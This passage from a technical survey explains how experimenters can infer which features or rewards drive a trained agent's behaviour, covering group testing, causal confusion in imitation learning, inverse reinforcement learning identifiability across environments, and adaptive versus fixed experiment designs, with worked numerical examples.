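Sometimes the experimenter only needs to know which features affect the agent's choice, not how much. The natural tool for this is *group testing*. In *Adaptive Group Testing as Channel Coding with Feedback*, Aldridge (2012) describes it as finding the defective items in a population by grouping items into test pools. For an agent, the experimenter would change a group of features at once. If the behaviour changes, at least one of those features matters. If it stays the same, none of them does, provided that their effects do not cancel out.

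Suppose exactly two of eight features matter. There are 8 × 7/2 = 28 possible pairs, and four yes-or-no tests have only 16 possible series of results, so the experimenter needs at least five tests. Five would be enough if the experimenter could divide the 28 pairs in any way. With tests of the form "does anything in this group matter?", the minimum is six.

Five tests can't guarantee an answer because at most 16 pairs may remain after the first. Only a group of two features achieves this, leaving 13 pairs if the behaviour changes and 15 if it doesn't. If it doesn't, the two relevant features are among the other six, and the next test must leave at most 8 pairs. But a group of one leaves 10 pairs if the behaviour doesn't change, a group of two leaves 9 if it does, and larger groups can leave even more. A counting bound therefore gives a minimum number of tests, which the available tests may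 not achieve.

For longer lists, *Group Testing on General Set-Systems* (2022) gives the known growth rates. If d of n features matter, an adaptive design needs about d × log₂(n/d) tests, plus a number proportional to d. A fixed design that must work for every possible set needs many more, on the order of d² log(n)/log(d) to d² log(n), unless it is simpler to test each feature separately. If five of 1,000 features matter, then ignoring constant factors, an adaptive design needs roughly 40 tests and a fixed one needs roughly 100 to 250.

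Aldridge nevertheless concludes that adapting "does not help much". He uses methods from communication theory to show that, if a small chance of error is allowed, adaptive and fixed designs have the same lower bound on the number of tests. The big advantage of adaptive designs therefore applies only when no error is acceptable.

An experimenter can also save tests by ruling out implausible sets of features. A fixed design then needs at most on the order of d times the logarithm of the number of plausible sets in tests. Separating ten likely pairs takes far fewer tests than separating all 499,500 pairs of 1,000 features.

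Konobeev and colleagues' algorithm also handles several direct causes. It finds one, holds it fixed and searches for the next. But the experimenter may have to test each remaining candidate under every combination of values of the causes already found, which means eight combinations once three on-off causes are known.

### Causal confusion in imitation learning

The closest published test of these ideas concerns imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert's recorded actions. Suppose a dashboard light comes on whenever a driver brakes. A program that sees the dashboard may learn to brake only when the light is on, even though braking turns on the light. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine studied this problem and tried to solve it with targeted experiments.

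They used two control tasks, MountainCar and Hopper, and three Atari games, Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In each, they gave the program an extra input that showed the expert's previous action. The program still predicted the expert's recorded actions almost perfectly, but when acting for itself it earned less reward than without that input, or needed many more demonstrations to do as well. They cite a similar result in simulated driving, where a program that saw the car's recent path predicted the expert better than one that didn't, but had about twice as many collisions (6.49 against 3.38).

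Statistical analysis of the recordings couldn't identify the true causes. In MountainCar, the previous state and action determined the current features, so once that state and action were known, even the true causes seemed to provide almost no information about the expert's current action. This violates faithfulness, as in CoinRun.

"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" starts with a list of hypotheses about which features influence the expert. Each of n features either does or does not, so there are 2ⁿ hypotheses, which comes to 8 for MountainCar, 16,384 for Hopper and over a billion for Pong. Instead of training a separate policy for each, the researchers trained one network while hiding random sets of features from it and telling it which ones were hidden. That network could then act on any of the hypotheses.

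They chose between the hypotheses in two ways. In the first, they ran the policies, picked the states where the policies disagreed most, and got the expert's actions in those states. In the second, they ran the policies for different sets of features and recorded the total reward of each run. Either way, they fitted a score that adds up a separate weight for each feature, so they had to estimate n weights instead of testing 2ⁿ sets. Additive weights would work for the 3, 3, 5 and 0 example but could miss two features that are useful only together.

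On MountainCar and Hopper, scoring whole runs and asking the expert both identified the true causes. Scoring took tens of runs, while another method, GAIL, needed about 1,500 on Hopper. Asking the expert also took few queries. DAgger, which repeatedly asks the expert about states that the program reaches, needed hundreds of queries on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to earn similar rewards. On the Atari games, only scoring whole runs worked. De Haan and colleagues think this is because agreement with the expert did not predict reward well enough.

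In one comparison on MountainCar, de Haan and colleagues used 30 runs or 20 expert queries to choose among eight sets of features, although three perfect yes-or-no tests could separate eight sets. One reason for the gap is that each run gave a noisy score for a single set instead of ruling out half the list. The choice of features also mattered. When they mixed the three features together by a random rotation, the average reward fell from −137 to −145 with runs and from −140 to −165 with queries.

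The first method could be adapted to an agent whose goal is unknown by putting that agent in the expert's place. The experimenter would build one policy for each candidate goal, look for states where these policies disagree most, and observe the agent there. This is an extrapolation, since de Haan and colleagues were looking for the features behind an expert's actions, not its goals. Scoring runs by reward would be harder to adapt, because it identifies the policy that performs the task best, not the one the agent resembles.

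### What has followed since 2019

Later work requires less of the experimenter. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) vary only the state in which a run starts, and need neither expert queries nor rewards. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never hides a feature that influences the expert. They tested it on two simple control tasks.

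*Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied de Haan and colleagues' approach to two simulated robot arms that pass a cube from one to the other. Six irrelevant cubes were always on the table in training. When they were removed, a standard method's success rate fell from 89 to 23 per cent. A method that searched over sets of image features succeeded 96 per cent of the time with the irrelevant cubes and 82 per cent without them. Varying the number and position of these cubes in training achieved up to 91 per cent without them, but required new demonstrations. The image had 153,600 features, so the search could sample only a tiny fraction of the possible sets.

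Causal confusion also affects programs that learn a reward function from people's preferences. According to *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a study of three robot tasks found that the confusion persisted even with many comparisons.

Researchers disagree about whether causal confusion explains these failures. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) reports that some instead attribute them to a shift in the states the program encounters once it acts on its own. Either way, most instances have needed their own remedy, and nobody has shown that any of these remedies works for another instance.

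Much of the recent testing concerns robot models that take camera images and written instructions. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) describes a removal test in which all the models still did well without any instruction, because the scene alone was enough to identify the task. When given a different instruction in a familiar scene, they tended to perform the task they had been trained on there.

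Conflict tests can also help identify which wrong rule a model follows. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) recombined positions (top or bottom) with colours (red or blue). The model GR00T-N1.6 followed instructions about position 100 per cent of the time and instructions about colour 5 per cent of the time. Guessing between two options would have given about 50 per cent, so 5 per cent suggests a consistent wrong rule. The word "red" triggered a downward movement wherever the red object was.

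*Embodied Interpretability* (2026) proposes replacing the pieces of a model's input one at a time with an average value and measuring how much the action changes. The number of tests grows in proportion to the number of pieces. Like other methods that make one change at a time, this one misses a shortcut that either of two pieces is enough to trigger, because replacing only one of them doesn't change the action.

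## How many environments recover a whole reward function

If an experimenter has no short list of candidate goals, they have to find the agent's reward in each of d states, which makes d unknown numbers. Behaviourally equivalent reward functions count as one, so the experimenter can set the lowest reward to 0 and the highest to 1, then look for the rest.

One environment is rarely enough. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) notes that rewards inferred from a single environment frequently fail in new ones. Depending on the assumptions, the number of environments needed can be two, or can grow with the logarithm of d or with d itself.

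### Finding the best and worst states

Amin and Singh start with a very powerful experimenter, who can decide where each action leads from each state. The agent always acts optimally, and the experimenter sees what it would do in every state. Their algorithm needs only two actions. (If the agent has more, the experimenter makes the extra ones duplicates of those two.)

The experimenter first pairs up the states. In each state, one action keeps the agent where it is and the other moves it to the partner state. The agent's choice shows which of the two states it values at least as much as the other. With d states, one environment holds d/2 pairs, so one experiment halves the candidates for the best state. The experimenter then pairs up the preferred states and repeats the process, which leaves a single best state after log₂(d) experiments. A similar tournament finds the worst state.

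With 64 states, each experiment halves the candidates for the best state, so finding it takes six experiments. Finding the worst state takes six more. The two tournaments could share experiments, although Amin and Singh do not do this. The losers of the opening round must include a worst state, and one environment can pair winners with winners and losers with losers, so six experiments would find both states.

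### Placing the other states with gambles

The experimenter now makes the best and worst states impossible to leave. In every other state, the agent can stay put or take a gamble that leads to the best state with probability p and otherwise to the worst. If the worst state is worth 0 and the best is worth 1, the gamble is worth p, so an agent that stays values its state at p or more.

The experimenter starts with p = 1/2 and then halves the remaining range each time. For a state worth 0.30, the search goes as follows:

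| Experiment | p | Agent | The state's value is between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | Gambles | 0 and 0.5 |
| 2 | 1/4 | Stays | 0.25 and 0.5 |
| 3 | 3/8 | Gambles | 0.25 and 0.375 |
| 4 | 5/16 | Gambles | 0.25 and 0.3125 |
| 5 | 9/32 | Stays | 0.28125 and 0.3125 |
| 6 | 19/64 | Stays | 0.296875 and 0.3125 |

Each state has its own p, so a single environment can perform one step of the search for all the remaining states. Narrowing every range to a width of ε takes log₂(1/ε) experiments. Amin and Singh prove in Theorem 4 that, unless the true reward function is constant, every estimated reward is then within ε of the true one on the 0-to-1 scale.

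Two tournaments and one set of gambles take 2 log₂(d) + log₂(1/ε) experiments, which is of order log(d/ε). For d = 64 and ε = 1/64, the total is 6 + 6 + 6 = 18. Sharing the tournaments reduces it to 12, which is exactly log₂(d/ε). A million states would take about 46 experiments at the same accuracy, or 26 with shared tournaments.

### Why so few experiments are enough

Eighteen experiments can locate 64 rewards because each experiment shows 64 choices. A choice between two actions carries at most one bit of information, so an experiment yields up to 64 bits.

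The experimenter needs about 384 bits in total. Identifying the best and worst states takes about 12 bits, because there are 64 × 63 ways to pick them, and placing each of the other 62 states in one of 64 ranges takes 6 bits. Each experiment yields at most 64 bits, so the minimum is six experiments. The algorithm uses more because the later rounds of a tournament involve only a few states, and the choices in the other states are not used.

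The experimenter needs many more observations if each run shows only one choice. The shared tournaments take 32 + 31 + 31 = 94 runs and the gambles take 62 × 6 = 372, for a total of 466. If the experimenter can start the agent in any state, these runs still need only 12 environments. But if the agent always starts in the same place and makes only one informative choice per run, each of the 466 choices may need its own environment. The number of environments then grows in proportion to d rather than log d.

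### When the experimenter has more or less control

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies a learner that must predict how a person would act in one task after another. The learner sees a demonstration only after making a seriously wrong prediction. The same mathematics applies to an experimenter who predicts a trained agent's behaviour in whatever environments come up.

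If an adversary picks the tasks, the expected number of mistakes is at least of order d × log(1/ε), where ε is now the largest loss that does not count as a mistake. In the proof, each task tests a single reward against a threshold in the middle of its remaining range. The learner can only guess, so it is wrong about half the time, and each answer halves only one of the d ranges. With 64 states and ε = 1/64, this comes to roughly 190 mistakes.

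The paper's learner has a much weaker guarantee, of order d² × log(d/ε). For the same 64 states, the explicit formula in the proof allows about 61,000 mistakes. The true worst case could be anywhere between these two figures.

Amin and colleagues also consider an experimenter who can add known rewards to the agent's own. In each state, the agent can stay or move to one fixed reference state, and the experimenter raises or lowers the added reward until the agent switches its choice. Reaching an accuracy of ε takes about log₂(1/ε) experiments however many states there are, or seven for an accuracy of 1/64 when rewards lie between −1 and 1. The experimenter doesn't need a tournament, because the agent's rewards are measured against the added reward instead of the best and worst states.

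### How two environments can be enough

An optimal agent shows which action it prefers but not by how much. An *entropy-regularised* agent shows both. It maximises its reward plus a bonus for spreading its choices evenly, weighted by a number λ, and as a result it takes action a in state s with probability

```
π(a|s) = exp( (Q(s,a) − V(s)) / λ )
```

Here Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then acting as well as possible, and V(s) is the value of being in state s. If the agent turns left 73 per cent of the time and right 27 per cent, left is worth λ more than right. If it turns left 88 per cent of the time, left is worth 2λ more. An optimal agent would turn left every time in both cases.

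Even exact probabilities from one environment leave one number per state undetermined, because Q combines the immediate reward with the value of what comes later. Cao and colleagues show that for any function v that gives a number to each state, the policy is best for the reward function

```
R(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) v(s′)
```

where T(s′|s,a) is the probability of moving to s′ and the sum runs over all next states. A second environment gives a second equation of this kind, with a v of its own. If the agent has the same rewards in both, then both equations must give the same R.

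This fixes R up to an added constant if the two environments are *value-distinguishing*. Let the second environment have transition probabilities T̃ and discount factor γ̃. The condition is that

```
w(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ T̃(s′|s,a) w̃(s′)   for all s and a
```

only when w or w̃ is constant. The left side is a change in the reward that would not affect behaviour in the first environment, and the right side is one that would not affect behaviour in the second. If the two sides can match only for constants, any other error in the reward would show up in at least one of the environments.

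Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a test that a computer can run. They build a matrix with a row for every combination of action and state, and a column for every state in each environment. The entries are those of I − γT for the first environment and I − γ̃T̃ for the second. The reward can be recovered up to a constant if and only if the matrix has rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. (The rank is the number of rows left after removing any that are combinations of others.)

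For a small invented example, take two squares, left and right, and two actions, stay and switch. The rules are the same in both environments, but the discount factor is 0.9 in environment A and 0.5 in environment B:

```
                 A: left   A: right   B: left   B: right
stay,   left       0.1        0         0.5        0
stay,   right      0          0.1       0          0.5
switch, left       1         −0.9       1         −0.5
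switch, right     −0.9        1        −0.5        1
```

The last two rows have the same sum as the first two, so one row is redundant. The other three are independent, so the rank is 3. This equals 2 × 2 − 1, so the pair passes.

In another example, the two states are a lamp being on or off. The lamp switches by itself, half the time in environment A and a tenth of the time in environment B, and neither of the agent's two buttons affects it. Each button has the same rows as the other, so the rank is only 2 and the pair of environments fails the test. Even if the agent strongly prefers the lamp on, its choice of buttons can't reveal that preference.

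Rolland and colleagues prove that if one variable, such as a lamp, changes independently of the agent and every other variable, no number of environments can identify the whole reward function, even if the agent controls everything else. Prediction may not require the whole function. In a 400-state grid where wind pushed the agent around, they never recovered the full reward, but after four wind patterns they had learned enough to find the best policy under any other pattern.

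Most pairs of environments without such a variable seem to pass. Rolland and colleagues generated random transition rules for 18 states and five actions, and the rank was 35, as required, in all 100 attempts. In a 100-square grid, changing how much noise affected the agent's moves was enough, and so was changing only the discount factor.

If the reward depends only on the state, one environment can be enough to recover it. Cao and colleagues prove this for cases where the agent's actions have sufficiently varied effects. In the two-square example, the stay and switch actions meet this condition, but the useless buttons do not.

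### Environments that barely differ

A pair of environments can pass the yes-or-no rank test and still be almost useless. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example with two states, which can be called home and away. The agent gets a reward of 1 at home and 0 away.

In one environment, the agent has a 75 per cent chance of ending up away, whatever it does. In the other, the chance is 25 per cent, except that taking one particular action when already away raises it by a small amount β. The pair passes the rank test for any β above zero.

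Suppose β is 0.01 and λ is 1. When away, an agent that likes home takes that action about 49.8 per cent of the time, and an agent with the opposite reward takes it about 50.2 per cent. Telling them apart with 95 per cent confidence would take roughly 130,000 observed choices. The two agents would behave very differently in a new environment where they could choose to stay at home or leave.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore measure the angle between the sets of reward changes that are undetectable in each environment. The wider the angle, the less harm an error in the observed policy can do. A related problem is that small errors in the transition probabilities can change the rank, so Rolland and colleagues work out how large a safety margin the test needs.

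Two sufficiently different environments are enough in principle, but when data are limited, the number of runs observed also matters. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) report their results by number of runs in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

### Why the counts differ

The example column below is for 64 states, two actions and an accuracy of 1/64 where accuracy matters.

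| Count | Example | Agent | Experimenter's control | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 environment | 1 | Entropy-regularised; values only states | None, if actions have varied effects | Exact probabilities in every state |
| 2 environments | 2 | Entropy-regularised; may value actions too | Two sufficiently different environments or discount factors | Exact probabilities in every state |
| Order log(1/ε) | 7 | Optimal; values only states | Can add any known reward | Best action in every state |
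| Order log(d/ε) | 12 to 18 | Optimal; values only states | Can set any transition rules | Best action in every state |
| At least order d × log(1/ε) mistakes | About 190 | Optimal; values only states | None; an adversary picks the tasks | Best behaviour, but only after a mistake |

Most of the difference comes from how much one environment can reveal. In the last row, a task reveals about one bit. In the rows above it with an optimal agent, an experiment reveals up to 64 bits. An exact probability can have infinitely many digits, so it could carry any number of bits.

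For entropy-regularised agents, it makes more sense to count real numbers than bits. If the reward depends on both state and action, 64 states and two actions give 128 unknown rewards, or 127 once the constant is set aside. One environment supplies one independent probability per state, or 64 in all, which is too few, but two environments supply 128. If the reward depends only on the state, 63 unknowns remain after setting aside the constant, and the 64 probabilities from one environment can be enough to determine them.

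### Do these assumptions hold for trained agents?

All the results assume that the agent responds well to the rules of each new environment, but a trained network can usually respond only to changes it observes during a run. An experimenter could tell a language model the odds of each gamble in words, but a game-playing network would need to see the odds displayed in a form it had learned to interpret during training.

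Retraining the agent in each new environment would teach it the new rules, but could also change its goal. Suppose a CoinRun agent pursues the end of the level. Retraining it with the usual coin reward in levels where the coin lies elsewhere may make it pursue the coin instead. The experiment would then measure a goal the original agent never had.

The same objection applies to changing the discount factor, which is set during training and can't be adjusted in the finished network. Skalse and Abate point out that it can also be hard to tell which discount factor produced a given policy. Using the wrong one can spoil the inference. But *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) shows that a wrong value of λ does much less harm, since it mainly changes the scale of the inferred rewards.

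The agent must also make the kind of mistakes the observer assumes. Skalse and Abate place the entropy-regularised model between perfect optimality and the more forgiving Boltzmann-rational model. None of these three models describes an agent that looks only a few steps ahead. In a simulated example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a short-sighted agent heads for a nearby reward because a better one is beyond its planning horizon. An observer who assumes Boltzmann-rational behaviour would conclude that the nearby reward was worth almost as much as the distant one.

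Many trained networks can be observed more directly than people because they output a probability for each action. An experimenter with access to the network can put it in any state of a simulator and read these probabilities instead of estimating them from thousands of runs. This is close to the kind of observation the two-environment results require. But the probabilities are useful only if they reflect how much the agent values each action, and training may not ensure that, especially in states the agent never visited.

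A programmer can rewrite the rules of a simple game, but someone testing a warehouse robot cannot make a left turn lead to the far end of the building. Amin and Singh first study an experimenter who can change the environment freely, but they call this unrealistic and go on to study one who can only choose from a fixed set of environments, such as mazes with different walls.

The number of states is probably the biggest obstacle. If a state is a camera image, there are far too many to list. The number of environments grows only with the logarithm of d, but each experiment still requires the agent's choice in every state. To get around this, researchers usually assume that the reward is a weighted sum of a few features, such as the distances to the coin and to the end wall, and then look for the weights.

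Assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of known features can make an unsolvable problem solvable. Rolland and colleagues studied a model of a company's investment decisions with 400 states, in which part of the state changed on its own. The rank was 552, below the required 799, so two environments could not reveal the whole reward function. When they assumed three known features, the same two environments determined it exactly. But the experimenter has to choose the features, and omitting one that matters is as misleading as leaving the true goal off a list of candidates.

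*IR³* (2026) notes that inverse reinforcement learning has seen limited use for checking language models after training on human feedback, and uses it to reconstruct what such a model has learned to pursue. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) applies a Bayesian version to a model trained to avoid toxic language. The method gives a probability distribution over possible reward functions, which narrows with successive rounds of evidence. It also flags unfamiliar prompts for which the inferred reward is unreliable.

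## Choosing experiments in advance or as results come in

In a *fixed design*, the experimenter chooses every experiment before seeing any result. In an *adaptive design*, each experiment, or each round of experiments, depends on earlier results. Research on causal graphs has found that adapting does not reduce the number of experiments needed in the worst case if each experiment can randomise many variables together, but that on some graphs it makes the number exponentially smaller if each experiment can randomise only one.

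### Why both answers are right

Suppose observation shows that 64 variables are all linked to one another but doesn't show the directions of the links. Assigning each variable a binary code gives a design of six experiments, all chosen in advance. Counting the observation, the total is seven, which Eberhardt and colleagues proved necessary in the worst case.

Choosing experiments as results come in does not reduce the number needed in the worst case, because each experiment can at best halve the largest group of variables whose order is unknown. Reducing a group of 64 variables to one therefore takes at least six experiments.

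Now suppose the 64 variables form a path, with each linked only to its neighbours, and each experiment can randomise only one. If two arrows pointed to the same variable, they would form a v-structure, which observation would have revealed. So one variable is the root, and every arrow points away from it:

```
1 ← 2 ← ... ← 28 ← 29 → 30 → ... → 63 → 64      (root at 29)
```

Randomising a variable shows where the root lies. If only its right-hand neighbour responds, the root is to the left. If both neighbours respond, the variable is the root. An adaptive experimenter can therefore start near the middle and halve the remaining candidates each time. If the root is variable 29, randomising variables 32, 16, 24, 28 and 30 is enough to find it. The search takes six interventions in the worst case.

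A fixed design needs 32 experiments. If the experimenter randomises neither variable 29 nor variable 30, a root at 29 and a root at 30 will produce the same results in every other experiment. The design must therefore randomise at least one of every two neighbouring variables, and the smallest design that does so randomises every second variable.

Most of those 32 interventions turn out to be unnecessary. Once the experimenter knows that the root is to the left of 32, randomising variables further right reveals nothing new, but a fixed design still includes those interventions. With the binary code, no experiment is wasted, because each one reveals directions that the others do not. The path also involves no waste if the experimenter can randomise every second variable at once, since a single experiment then reveals every arrow.

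Goal tests can resemble either case. The three room tests for eight candidate goals each halve the list whatever the other tests show, so an adaptive experimenter would also need three. (Group testing falls in between, with adaptivity helping most when no error is acceptable.)

Testing how much further the mouse will go for the cheese is more like the path. Suppose the mouse switches to the dish once the cheese is some number of steps further away, from 1 to 63, or never switches. Trying one distance shows only whether the mouse has switched by that point. An experimenter who chooses each distance after seeing the previous result can find which of the 64 possibilities is true with six distances, while one who chooses them all in advance has to include all 63.

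### How much a few rounds save

Halving the list means waiting for each result before setting up the next experiment. Choo and Shiragur (2023), in *Adaptivity Complexity for Causal Graph Discovery*, point out that a deadline may not allow this, and that coordinating each round of discussion between scientists and laboratory staff takes effort. They therefore study designs with r rounds, in which all the interventions in a round can run in parallel.

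They compare these designs with the *verification number*, the smallest number of interventions needed to confirm a graph that someone has already guessed correctly. For the path, it is 1, because randomising the root makes both neighbours respond, and no other graph would produce that result. For 64 variables that are all linked, it is 32. Any design that finds a graph also proves it correct, so no design can use fewer interventions than the verification number.

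For single-variable interventions on n variables, Choo and Shiragur give an r-round design whose total is at most a constant times

```
q × n^(1/q) × (verification number),   where q is the smaller of r and log₂(n)
```

They also prove that, in the worst case, no r-round design can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The table gives their factor, q × n^(1/q), for n = 64. The other two columns, calculated separately, show the smallest total number of experiments that is sure to be enough for the path and the price test.

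| Rounds | Choo and Shiragur's factor | Interventions on the path | Distances in the price test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 32 | 63 |
| 2 | 16 | 10 | 14 |
| 3 | 12 | 7 | 9 |
| 6 | 12 | 6 | 6 |

The factor is the same for three rounds as for six, but it leaves out constant multiples, so it is only a rough guide to the actual numbers.

With two rounds on the path, the experimenter first randomises six evenly spaced variables. This leaves seven stretches of eight or nine variables, and the results show which stretch contains the root. In the second round, the experimenter randomises every second variable in that stretch, which takes at most four more interventions. For the price test, the experimenter first tries seven evenly spaced distances, then the seven distances between the two neighbouring ones where the mouse's choice changed.

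Choo and Shiragur extend the same idea to branching graphs by choosing variables that cut the graph into pieces of similar size. For example, four well-chosen variables can cut a tree of 16 variables into pieces of at most four. In their simulations, too, allowing more rounds generally meant fewer interventions.

Most of the saving comes from the second round. In the price test, the second round saves 49 distances, the third saves 5, and the next three save 3 in total. So when testing an agent, it makes sense to start with a batch of widely spread tests, then run one or two more batches on whatever remains unclear. This is an extrapolation from causal graphs, but the arithmetic of the price test is the same.

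An experimenter with time for only one round can settle for a partial answer. Ghassami and colleagues fix the number of single-variable interventions and choose them to reveal as many arrow directions as possible. On the 64-variable path, six evenly spaced interventions reveal the directions of at least 55 of the 63 arrows, wherever the root is. That may be enough, unless the experimenter cares about an arrow whose direction is still unknown. Repeating such batches gives a design between fixed and fully adaptive.

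### Choosing from a limited set of environments

When the aim is to recover a whole reward function, there is usually no obvious midpoint to test. Amin and Singh's unrestricted algorithm creates midpoints with gambles, but few experimenters can rewrite the rules so freely. Amin and Singh therefore also give a *greedy* method for choosing from whatever environments are available:

1. Keep every reward function that could explain the behaviour seen so far.
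2. For each available environment, work out which policies an agent with one of those reward functions might follow, and find the policy that would rule out the fewest of them.
3. Use the environment where even that least helpful result would rule out the most.
4. Observe the agent, discard the reward functions that no longer fit, and repeat.

There are infinitely many reward functions, so "most" and "fewest" refer to volume, or to probability if the experimenter considers some reward functions more likely than others.

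Their Theorem 5 compares the greedy method with the best possible strategy. Let OPT be the largest share of reward functions that any strategy can guarantee to rule out with n experiments. The greedy method rules out at least OPT − ε after n × ln(OPT/ε) experiments.

The proof shows that each greedy choice closes at least 1/n of the remaining gap to OPT. If n is 5, each experiment leaves at most 80 per cent of the previous gap. After 21 experiments, the gap is below 0.01, because 0.8²¹ is about 0.009. (The theorem's simpler formula gives about 23 experiments.) So in the worst case, the greedy method might take four or five times as many experiments as the best strategy.

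An experimenter can rule out a large share of the reward functions and still know little about the reward in any one state. With 100 states, narrowing the possible range of each reward by just 5 per cent rules out about 99.4 per cent of the reward functions, because only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent, of the original volume remains.

Amin and Singh therefore measured accuracy directly in simulated 10-by-10 mazes, where the experimenter could choose only the walls. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. The experimenter saw which way the agent would go from every square. An exact greedy choice would have taken too much computation, so in each round they generated ten random mazes and used 1,000 sampled reward functions to pick the best one.

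After 25 rounds, the greedy method's largest error in any square's reward was 0.27 on average. The better of two non-adaptive methods had an error of 0.97, which the greedy method reached after 16 rounds. An error of 0.97 could make a square worth 1 look almost worthless. With only one maze, even the best result had an error above 5.

Both non-adaptive methods drew mazes at random rather than following a carefully planned fixed design. The experiment therefore shows that choosing mazes carefully beats choosing them at random, but not how much of the gain came from adapting to the results.

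### Choosing where a wrong guess would cost most

Amin and Singh's method counts every difference between reward functions, including differences that would never affect what the agent does. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead look for the environment where the experimenter's present uncertainty would do the most harm. They choose the environment T that gives

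```
max over T, min over π, average over R of [ V*(R,T) − V(π,R,T) ]
```

Here V*(R,T) is the most reward any policy could get in T if the true reward function were R, and V(π,R,T) is the reward policy π would get. The average weights each R by its probability given the behaviour so far. The experimenter finds the policy with the smallest expected loss in each environment, then picks the environment where that smallest loss is largest.

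Suppose the coin and the end of the level are equally likely to be the agent's goal, and reaching the actual goal is worth 1. In a level with the coin at the end, a policy that goes there loses nothing under either goal. In a second level, the coin and the end are in opposite directions and the agent can reach only one, so every policy has an expected loss of at least 0.5. The method therefore picks the second level, which is an ordinary conflict test.

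It also provides a stopping rule. The experimenter can stop when the expected loss is zero in every available environment, because the average of the remaining reward functions then gives an optimal policy in all of them. The experimenter may still be unsure of some rewards, but this makes no difference in those environments.

Kleine Buening and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that goes to the nearest of three goal squares while avoiding lava. Watching it repeatedly in one maze would reveal only the nearest goal. Watching it in three mazes, each chosen after seeing its behavior in the previous ones, revealed all three goals and most of the lava. When environments take a lot of work to build, they suggest considering a small new set in each round instead of preparing them all at the start.

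### Choosing where the results would be most informative

Kleine Buening and colleagues gave no guarantee of how many observations their method would take. Villin and colleagues provide one for a related method, assuming that the agent is entropy-regularised and that its reward is a weighted sum of known features.

They measure how much the agent's behaviour in each environment would change if its reward changed slightly in a given direction, such as valuing the coin more. If the behaviour would change a lot, a few runs there reveal a lot about that part of the reward. If it wouldn't change at all, no number of runs there would help.

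Let H be the table (a matrix) of all the information collected so far, and H_P the information that another round in environment P would add. The experimenter picks the environment with the largest

```
gain(P) = ‖ H^(−1/2) H_P H^(−1/2) ‖
```

The double bars stand for the largest proportional increase in any direction. Suppose the experimenter has 20 units of information about the value of the coin and 2 about the value of the end wall. Environment A would add 5 units about the coin, a gain of 5/20 = 0.25. Environment B would add only 1 unit about the wall, but that is a gain of 1/2 = 0.5, so B is the better choice.

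The calculation depends on the agent's true reward, which the experimenter has to estimate, so the method begins with a *warm-up* that uses every environment in turn. The guarantee applies once the warm-up has provided enough information in every direction that the environments can reveal. The experimenter cannot calculate exactly when that will be, so Villin and colleagues used a third of the runs for the warm-up in their main experiments.

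After the warm-up, adaptive choice shrinks the worst loss in any available environment roughly in inverse proportion to the total number of runs. The rate depends on how many directions of the reward the environments can reveal, not on how many environments there are, although a larger set of environments makes the warm-up longer. When environments are taken in rotation, the analysis guarantees only a rate that worsens with the number of environments. With 100 environments and 10 directions, the guaranteed limit on the loss is about ten times lower for adaptive choice than for rotation, although rotation may do better in practice than its guarantee.

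If changing the environment takes a lot of work, the experimenter can observe several runs in each round. Up to a certain number of runs per round, the guarantee depends only on the total number of runs. Beyond that number, more runs in the same environment don't improve it.

If no available environment reveals a particular direction of the reward, then however many runs there are, the experimenter may make wrong predictions in a new environment where that direction matters. For example, if all the available CoinRun levels have solid walls, choosing among them better would not help, but adding a level with a gap in the wall would.

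### When choosing helped and when it did not

Villin and colleagues tested the method on sets of 100 mazes. Each maze had 49 squares, three of which were goals of different value. When they chose adaptively from the start, they needed 20 runs to reach the accuracy that rotation reached with 100. The version with a warm-up caught up after about 60 runs.

The adaptive method often picked unsolvable mazes, which made up about a third of the total. If the agent cannot reach any goal, it wanders evenly, which shows that the squares it can reach are all worth the same to it. Kleine Buening and colleagues' method would tend to avoid such mazes, because no policy can lose much reward in them. A trained network might behave oddly in a maze it cannot solve, so the benefit of using unsolvable mazes may not carry over to real agents.

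Villin and colleagues also built sets of ten environments that differed from one another in controlled ways. In a *uniformly diverse* set, what the experimenter learns in one environment carries over to the others about equally poorly. In an *arbitrarily diverse* set, some environments have much in common and others are isolated. After 100 runs, they tested the inferred rewards in 1,000 new environments. The table shows the worst loss, multiplied by 100:

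| How the experimenter chose environments | Uniformly diverse | Arbitrarily diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptively from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Adaptively after a warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| All in advance, by expected information | 3.13 | 13.54 |
| In rotation | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| By Kleine Buening and colleagues' method | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| One environment throughout | 18.18 | 24.36 |

In the uniformly diverse sets, the adaptive method used the environments about equally often, so it was almost the same as rotation. Using several environments mattered far more than how the experimenter chose them. In the arbitrarily diverse sets, the adaptive method reduced the loss by about a third compared with rotation.

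A carefully planned fixed design achieved most of that reduction. Villin and colleagues chose all the environments in advance by calculating the expected information for an agent with no preferences. This design did nearly as well as adapting in the arbitrarily diverse sets, but worse than rotation in the mazes. An agent with no preferences may be a poor stand-in for one that heads for a goal and waits there. Rotation may be safer for an experimenter who must plan in advance and can't reliably predict which environments will be informative.

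### When an early mistake misdirects later tests

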